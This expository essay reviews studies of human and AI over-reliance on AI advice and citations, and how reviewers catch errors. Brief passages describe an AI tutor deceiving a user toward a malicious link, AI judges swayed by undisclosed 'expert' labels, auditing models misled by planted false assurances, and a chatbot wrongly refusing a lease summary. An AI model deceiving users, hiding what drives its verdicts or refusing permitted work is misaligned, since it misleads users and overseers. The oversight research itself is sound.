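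A later round, in which the groups worked at the same time, suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. The combined system was 90.3% accurate with unaided raters and 90.5% accurate with raters who saw search results and quotations. Raters who saw the assistant's whole output, including its confidence, did worse on the low-confidence sentences than unaided raters (70.0% against 74.1%, *p* = 0.004).

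In the detection model, practice had raised *u*, the share of errors that people catch without citations, so help could add less. A company that tested an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it had stopped being useful. These raters had become better at checking facts in general, though, and had not necessarily learned when the assistant fails.

Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Unaided raters with the bonus did better than those without it on the sentences that the assistant got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), although their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Among raters offered the bonus, those who saw reasoning and labels still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters. A lack of reward for being careful therefore doesn't fully explain their over-reliance.

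### A follow-up with harder questions

Quotations suit fact-checking because a web page often contains the answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, long stories and transcripts in which an AI system might be deceiving its user. They compared GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with people recruited online.

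For the questions on which the model was least confident, some participants saw its two leading answers, each with a brief explanation. Others saw the question divided into smaller tasks and filled in the ones about which the model was unsure. The model then combined the pieces into a final answer. The results below cover 122 low-confidence questions:

| Condition | Accuracy when the AI was right (46 questions) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
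|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two leading answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller tasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (*p* = 0.006), but the 5.3-point gain when it was wrong could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.213). Participants adopted a suggestion 61% of the time even when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as over-reliance. That goes somewhat beyond the figures, because participants with suggestions did no worse than unaided ones when the AI was wrong. Unaided participants missed about four in five of those questions, so many who adopted a wrong suggestion would have been wrong anyway. The difference between the two gains is also uncertain. Based on the reported intervals, it is about 12 points (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 26).

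This makes the two experiments easier to reconcile. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters working without the assistant were right about most of the sentences it got wrong, so its conclusions could lead raters who used it away from correct answers. Xu and colleagues' participants had fewer correct answers for an assistant to overturn. A trained reviewer who knows the refund policy is more like Jain and colleagues' raters, and may have more to lose from a persuasive mistake.

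Suggestions seemed to help most when they made an answer easier to check, such as by pointing to one possibility in a long story. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion when the second was correct. This resembles the problem of an uncited exception, but here the alternative was already on the screen.

Dividing questions into smaller tasks failed completely on the deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided the transcript into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People who check only the items a model selects can miss the question they were supposed to answer.

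The model's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions people should handle. Combining unaided human and AI answers raised accuracy on the main test set only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The human majority was right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence didn't identify them well. On the deception transcripts, confidence was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A company would have to test whether confidence predicts errors on its own task before using it to decide what people see.

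### Fake references and the preferences of judges

Raters often compare two answers instead of checking one, so a citation can also influence training by affecting which answer they prefer. In an early experiment, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues tested whether fake references and other superficial changes sway human and AI judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes the weaknesses the experiment revealed as overlooking misinformation and being swayed by signs of authority and attractive formatting. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) cites the experiment for the finding that AI judges treat references as a mark of quality whether or not they are relevant.

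Later tests of AI judges have had mixed results. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that adding real references to answers didn't sway GPT-4o-mini. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real, fabricated or no citations. Both real and fabricated citations increased the models' errors. Fabricated citations raised error rates most when attached to true claims, by 3 to 22 points. Legal claims were less affected than those in other fields.

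AI judges with access to evidence can still be swayed by a supposed expert. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that confirmed a database transfer had moved all 200 rows, but still gave the transfer a failing verdict after receiving a false "expert" assessment that it hadn't. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert and rarely mentioned the label in their written reasons. A person reading those reasons would therefore usually not learn that the label had influenced the verdict.

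No one appears to have closely replicated the human half of the 2024 experiment. Votes on real AI answers provide weaker evidence, because nobody deliberately varied the citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two answers to their own questions. Answers with more sources tended to win. In a subset of about 800 conversations, citations irrelevant to the claims beside them were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones were (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). *OmniScientist* (2025) also reports that people voting on literature reviews favoured those with more citations.

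*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Miroyan and colleagues' finding. In 12,249 comparisons by researchers, answers with more citations were slightly less likely to win, while answers that drew on a wider range of sources were slightly more likely to. The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Hou and colleagues held the range of sources constant, so their citation count partly measures how often an answer cites the same sources again, whereas Miroyan and colleagues counted the sources themselves. The voters in Miroyan and colleagues' study were also members of the public, who may be more easily impressed than researchers.

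People did penalize mismatches between an answer's numbered citations and its reference list, which, unlike irrelevant sources, can be spotted without opening anything. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, Hou and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatches was associated with a 10.1-point lower chance of winning. AI judges showed no clear penalty for mismatches, but they did mark answers down when the researchers scrambled the titles or changed the dates in the reference list. Oddly, the judges penalized incorrect past years more than impossible future ones.

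### Policy clauses shown to raters

Many AI developers publish policies for how their models should behave, and a model could cite a clause from such a policy to justify an answer or a refusal. No one seems to have published an experiment that tested whether raters catch more of the model's mistakes when they are shown the clause.

*SpecEval* (2025) comes closest to addressing this question. Crowdworkers judged whether 60 responses from three models complied with statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. But the researchers supplied the statements, so the raters weren't checking rules that a model had cited to justify its response. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of content moderation, says that models can highlight relevant policy clauses and so reduce the work of matching posts to rules. This could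 lead moderators to check more carefully or to check less.

Evidence-only help may not work as well for clauses as it did for facts. In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the question is whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. The assistant quotes one page that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g and another that lists an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg. A rater who trusts the pages can nearly settle the question by comparing the two numbers.

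Reading a rule often doesn't settle whether a response complies with it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used three AI evaluators to judge whether responses complied with the Model Spec, and they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). One response was a detailed home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the user wanted. The evaluators disagreed about whether it met the requirement to be factual. It contained no false statement, but a reader could reasonably think the omissions were misleading, and quoting the requirement wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

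Human experts can disagree just as much. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners gave the same answer 1, 7 and 8 points. The candidate had reached the right result and reasoned well but hadn't named the relevant section. One examiner considered the omission decisive, and the others treated it as a minor fault. The marking regulation allowed both judgments.

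This makes errors harder to define and to catch. Jain and colleagues could score raters against the majority view of three fact-checkers because most of the sentences had an answer that more searching could confirm. When a clause is ambiguous, a two-to-one majority may show only which reading is more common. Neumann and colleagues add that a model interprets a community's rules based on how language was used in the past, so it may misjudge what words mean there now.

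Removing the model's verdict may also help less when raters are shown policy clauses. Suppose a chatbot refuses to summarize a tenant's lease and cites a policy against giving legal advice. A rater who sees only that clause must still decide whether a summary counts as advice, and the choice of clause already favours refusal. If the policy elsewhere allows the chatbot to explain documents that users provide, a rater who misses that exception and approves the refusal would help train the chatbot to refuse similar requests.

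## Ways to get citations checked

A reviewer can miss a bad citation by not opening it, or by opening it and overlooking the fault. In the detection model from the first section, fixing the first problem raises the checking rate, *c*, and fixing the second raises the detection rate after checking, *d*. Some remedies change when people see the AI system's answer, some warn people to check it or require them to, and some have software do the checking.

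### Judging before seeing the advice

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a hasty conclusion. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested them with 199 people recruited online who received AI advice. From photographs of meals, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system offered a suggestion with an explanation, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

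In the ordinary designs, participants saw the suggestion immediately. In the forcing designs, they either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These are the results for picking the ingredient when the AI system was wrong:

| Design | Right ingredient | The AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
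| No AI | 49% | | |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% | 26% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The forcing row also pools three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so we can't tell how well answering first works by itself.

Across all meals, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI system was right. Forcing seems to have made people more reluctant to follow suggestions, whether right or wrong.

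Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings support this only weakly. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but their willingness to use the system did not differ significantly (3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without). The better evidence is that the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI system was wrong. An employer who chooses review software by staff preference could therefore choose the version that lets more errors through.

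Later studies have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In a simulated legal setting, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people's verdicts were more accurate before they received wrong AI support than after it. This shows the value of a judgement made without AI influence, but not whether people keep to it after seeing the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, readers gave their own answer first, and wrong AI feedback still lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points (9.6 for students).

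### When the reviewer and the AI system make the same mistake

The most detailed recent test is in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026). In one of its three experiments, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was right 92.5% of the time. For some pairs they saw the system's prediction together with the faces, and for others they decided alone first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer.

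Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance, at the cost of more rejections of correct advice. That describes how people responded to advice once they saw it. The final decisions on all the pairs, calculated here from the reported percentages, show the opposite:

| | Prediction shown with the faces | Prediction shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision differed from a wrong prediction | 72% | 62% |
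| Final decision differed from a correct prediction | 6.0% | 4.3% |

When the AI system was wrong, participants deciding alone were right 74% of the time. About one in six of those who were right gave up their answer when the system then contradicted them. The 26% who were wrong had made the same mistake as the system, so they saw no disagreement and had no reason to look again. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements.

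The kettle decision could easily go wrong this way. An employee who remembers the 30-day limit would decide to refuse, see that the assistant also recommends refusal, and approve that recommendation, though neither had considered clause 9.1.

Letting people request advice didn't solve the problem either. In another of the experiments, participants asked for the prediction on 26.5% of the pairs. They followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They probably asked when they were unsure, which is when they were least able to spot a mistake.

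*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of displaying an AI system's advice. It found that the display changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. Participants overrode the system in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Because the system was right 75% of the time, people could do more harm than good even if they were fairly selective about when to override it.

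What a reviewer has to write down first may matter as much as the timing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence before the software reveals a language model's answer. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first answer. A refund system could similarly require the employee to name the governing clause before seeing which clause the assistant cited. Someone who has to name a clause is more likely to open the policy than someone who only has to choose "approve" or "refuse", though nobody has tested this.

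### Warnings

A warning is easier to add than a new workflow, and it can get more people to check. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both tasks. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked those answers.

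Some students said they already trusted AI with mathematics, and others said the time limit, which imitated a real deadline, had kept them from checking. The tasks also differ, because a reader can compare a summary with its source, whereas checking a calculation may mean redoing it. If that helped to produce the difference, a warning should do more to get reviewers to open a cited clause than to get them to check whether it applies. The experiment measured how often students checked, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

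In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) measured people's errors in classifying images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated, a task that people can do well alone. A simulated AI system repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. People were less likely to follow its mistakes when told that it was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also helped.

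In the third experiment, participants who received the warning but no AI advice made fewer errors than those who received both. The warning therefore reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't remove it, so detection stayed below *u*, the rate for people working without the aid.

General warnings can also change attitudes without changing decisions. In two experiments with 1,223 participants, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that an advance warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated text but barely reduced a misleading article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce that influence. A note saying "this citation does not support the refusal" should likewise be more useful than a banner saying that AI can make mistakes, but somebody has to find the bad citation first.

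Feedback and pay can also help. Scientific American reports a Wharton School experiment in which telling participants after each item whether they had been right, or paying them for correct answers, reduced but did not eliminate deference to faulty AI. Reviewers in most jobs never get such feedback. An employer could provide some by adding a few recommendations known to be wrong to the queue and later telling reviewers which of them they had approved.

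### A court rule that requires verification

Courts can require people to check citations. New York's court system adopted an AI policy, Part 161, in March 2026, which took effect on 1 June. Williams explains that it includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. The rule requires anyone who files a document prepared with AI to "carefully review" it and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Signing the document certifies that the review took place, and a false certification can lead to sanctions. The rule applies equally to lawyers and people representing themselves.

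The rule's explicit duty to "independently ensure" covers only fabrication, so a filer could meet it by searching for each cited case. Careful review should also catch some real decisions that don't support the argument, but the rule doesn't specify what careful review involves.

Williams doesn't measure the rule's effect, and argues that New York's rules generally substitute procedure for evidence. National ethics guidance tells lawyers to decide how much to verify AI output based on the tool and the task. That requires evidence about how each tool fails at each task, and most of that evidence doesn't exist.

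The model rule may have only a modest effect, because New York already held everyone who signs a filing responsible for it, and the rule mostly spells out that duty. The threat of punishment also doesn't stop everyone. A lawyer sanctioned in Alabama in April had promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence of the filing. The rule also doesn't give self-represented litigants access to a paid legal database.

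For the reasons given earlier, the count of court incidents couldn't isolate the rule's effect. A better test would be to look up every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after judges adopted the rule, then compare the change in the share of false citations with the change for judges who didn't adopt it. Comparing changes would be more informative than comparing levels because judges who adopt the rule may have seen more false citations to begin with.

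### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. The article emphasizes this risk for systems that give information or recommendations for a person to decide on. High-risk uses include helping judges research and interpret the law, but a shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

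Under the Act's original 2024 text, these duties would begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Someone who checks the date against the 2024 text alone could therefore get it wrong, like the employee with the old printout of the refund policy.

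The article calls for awareness of automation bias, but the warning experiments suggest that awareness gives only partial protection. Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. A provider could show overseers a notice about automation bias without measuring how many wrong outputs they accept.

### Automatic citation checkers

Software can check citations without getting bored or assuming that a colleague has already looked. The Princeton benchmark introduced in the first section tests how well AI can check legal citations. Liu and colleagues built it from 1,000 excerpts of briefs filed before 2022, with errors planted in half the excerpts, and 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. These 1,300 items contained 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 were faulty. The researchers tested AI agents on 390 of the items and let them search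 the web and a free database of court opinions.

The two main measures are

recall = faults correctly flagged / all faults

precision = faults correctly flagged / all flags

Recall is the software's detection rate. The F1 score combines it with precision:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high. GPT-5, working as an agent, had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. Solving the formula for precision gives

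precision = F1 · recall / (2 · recall − F1) = 0.550 · 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 40.8%

So about 59 of every 100 flags were counted as false alarms. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the agents also found more than ten real typos by the original lawyers.

A newer system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, was much more selective:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
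| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 score | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| False flags per sound citation (estimated) | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The last row assumes that the test items had the same share of faulty citations as the full benchmark. That share was about a quarter, far higher than in a carefully written brief. For a brief with 50 citations, one of them faulty, the estimates imply that GPT-5 would raise about 20 false flags and Claude Code about three. GPT-5 would be more likely to flag the faulty citation, but a clerk might stop reading the flags before reaching it. Newer models have since replaced both, so current tools may do better.

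Performance also depended on the type of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of misquotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The misquotations were planted by swapping a word or two for synonyms, which is easy to detect once the software has the opinion's text. Real misrepresentations may be subtler than those in the test.

GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, with a limit of 30. Liu and colleagues found that when it missed a non-existent case, a mismatched name or a misquotation, it had run out of steps 36.7% of the time, often after repeating a failed search. The excerpts typically contained two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000.

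### Sources behind a paywall

Some of the failures came from gaps in the free database, CourtListener, rather than from reasoning. It was missing 132 of the correct citations in the test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25.0% of these, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 65.9%, apparently treating a missing record as proof that the case was invented. A person without a subscription to a paid database could make the same mistake.

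Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers often appear only in Westlaw and LexisNexis, which explains much of the difficulty with page references. Liu and colleagues cite charges of up to $100 for a single search in a commercial database. CourtListener also doesn't record whether a decision is still good law, so an agent restricted to it could confirm an overruled case as accurate.

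Canada has a free national legal database, CanLII, and one Canadian tribunal has written that a simple search there is all it takes to confirm that a case exists. But CanLII does not allow automated agents, as Liu and colleagues point out, so open-source checking software can't use it to verify citations.

A shop doesn't have this problem with its own policy. Its assistant and its reviewers can read the whole text, so a simple program could confirm that clause 4.3 exists, is current and contains the quoted words. Reviewers could then spend their time deciding whether the clause applies.

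### Checkers that believe reassuring reports

An automatic checker helps reviewers mainly by flagging suspicious citations, but this also implies that the rest are probably fine. A reviewer who believes that will stop opening unflagged citations, including the faulty ones the checker missed. AI reviewers can have the same weakness.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested AI models that audit computer code for security flaws. Each model read code together with notes from an analysis tool. The researchers had falsified some of the notes to show either a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or the absence of a check that it contained (a false alarm). The models could test every note against the code.

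The false assurances closely resembled misgrounded citations. One was that line 12 made sure a number wasn't negative, when it didn't. One model detected 75% of real flaws when given true notes about the same operations, but only 64% when given false assurances. In a follow-up with seven other models, detection fell by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them. Two of the first four models kept their detection rates, partly because they called most code unsafe regardless of the notes.

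False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. For the model whose accuracy fell from 75% to 64%, they raised accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. Assurances instead led models to stop searching. If people reviewing citations behave similarly, a checker's false flags will take up their time, while its false reassurances will lead them to make errors.

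Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably help, and the most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. They got better results by checking each of the tool's claims in a separate step, then showing the auditing model which ones had failed. This recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances for one model (*p* = 0.002), but for a second the gain was half as large and not significant. A citation checker could do the same by giving one model only the clause and the statement attached to it, without the recommendation.

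Evidence on whether assistance helps people check work is sparse and not encouraging. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues studied people verifying the results of published research. AI assistance gave them no measurable advantage and was associated with finding fewer major errors.

### Searching for the rule nobody cited

All of these remedies start from an existing answer or citation. A warning sends the employee to clause 4.3, which matches the assistant's claim. A court's duty to verify covers the authorities in the document. Software that extracts citations and looks them up will miss clause 9.1 because the assistant didn't cite it. The Princeton benchmark has no category for missing authorities, so a recall of 84.4% doesn't measure how often they are caught. Judging first can help, but only if the reviewer looks beyond the first clause that seems to fit.

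A thorough check of what is present may make an omission harder to notice. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, Liu and Gao's model judged 10 pairs correctly when auditing without notes. When they turned the tool's notes into a checklist, the model judged only five or six correctly, because it more often labeled code safe after working through the list.

In an independent search, a second person or AI system would receive the customer's request, the date of purchase and the whole refund policy, but not the recommended refusal or the clause cited for it. They would then list every clause that might govern a broken kettle returned after 41 days. If the list includes clause 9.1 and the assistant didn't cite it, the reviewer can open that clause and check whether it applies.

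The second search helps less if it tends to miss the same exceptions as the first. Suppose the assistant overlooks a relevant exception in 10% of decisions and the second search does so in 20%. If the failures are unrelated, both miss it in 2% of decisions. If the second search fails whenever the first does, both miss it in 10%, the same as without the second search. Two searches by the same model could easily fail together, for instance because both look for "refund" and clause 9.1 uses only the word "returns".

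Literature reviews give some idea of the possible benefit. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two separate human screenings together found 98.1% of the eligible records. Combining human and AI screening matched that but left more records to read. Repeated runs of the same language model kept different records even when their totals were similar, so a second run may find something the first missed. However, these screeners worked through a fixed set of records, while someone searching a policy has to recognize a relevant clause without knowing how many there are.

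Keeping human and AI judgements separate also appears to improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice* compared two arrangements. In the usual one, a person decides after seeing AI advice. In the other, the person and the AI system judge each case separately, and people make the final choice without the AI's influence. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, which contained more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as medical diagnosis and misinformation. However, none of the tasks involved finding a missing rule, and two separate judges can still make the same mistake.

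A full search takes much of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so few organizations would run one for every decision. They could run it on the most serious cases and on a random sample of the rest. If a shop searched its policy from scratch for 200 randomly chosen refusals and found an overlooked exception in 10 of them, it could estimate that about 5% of its refusals had the same fault, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%.
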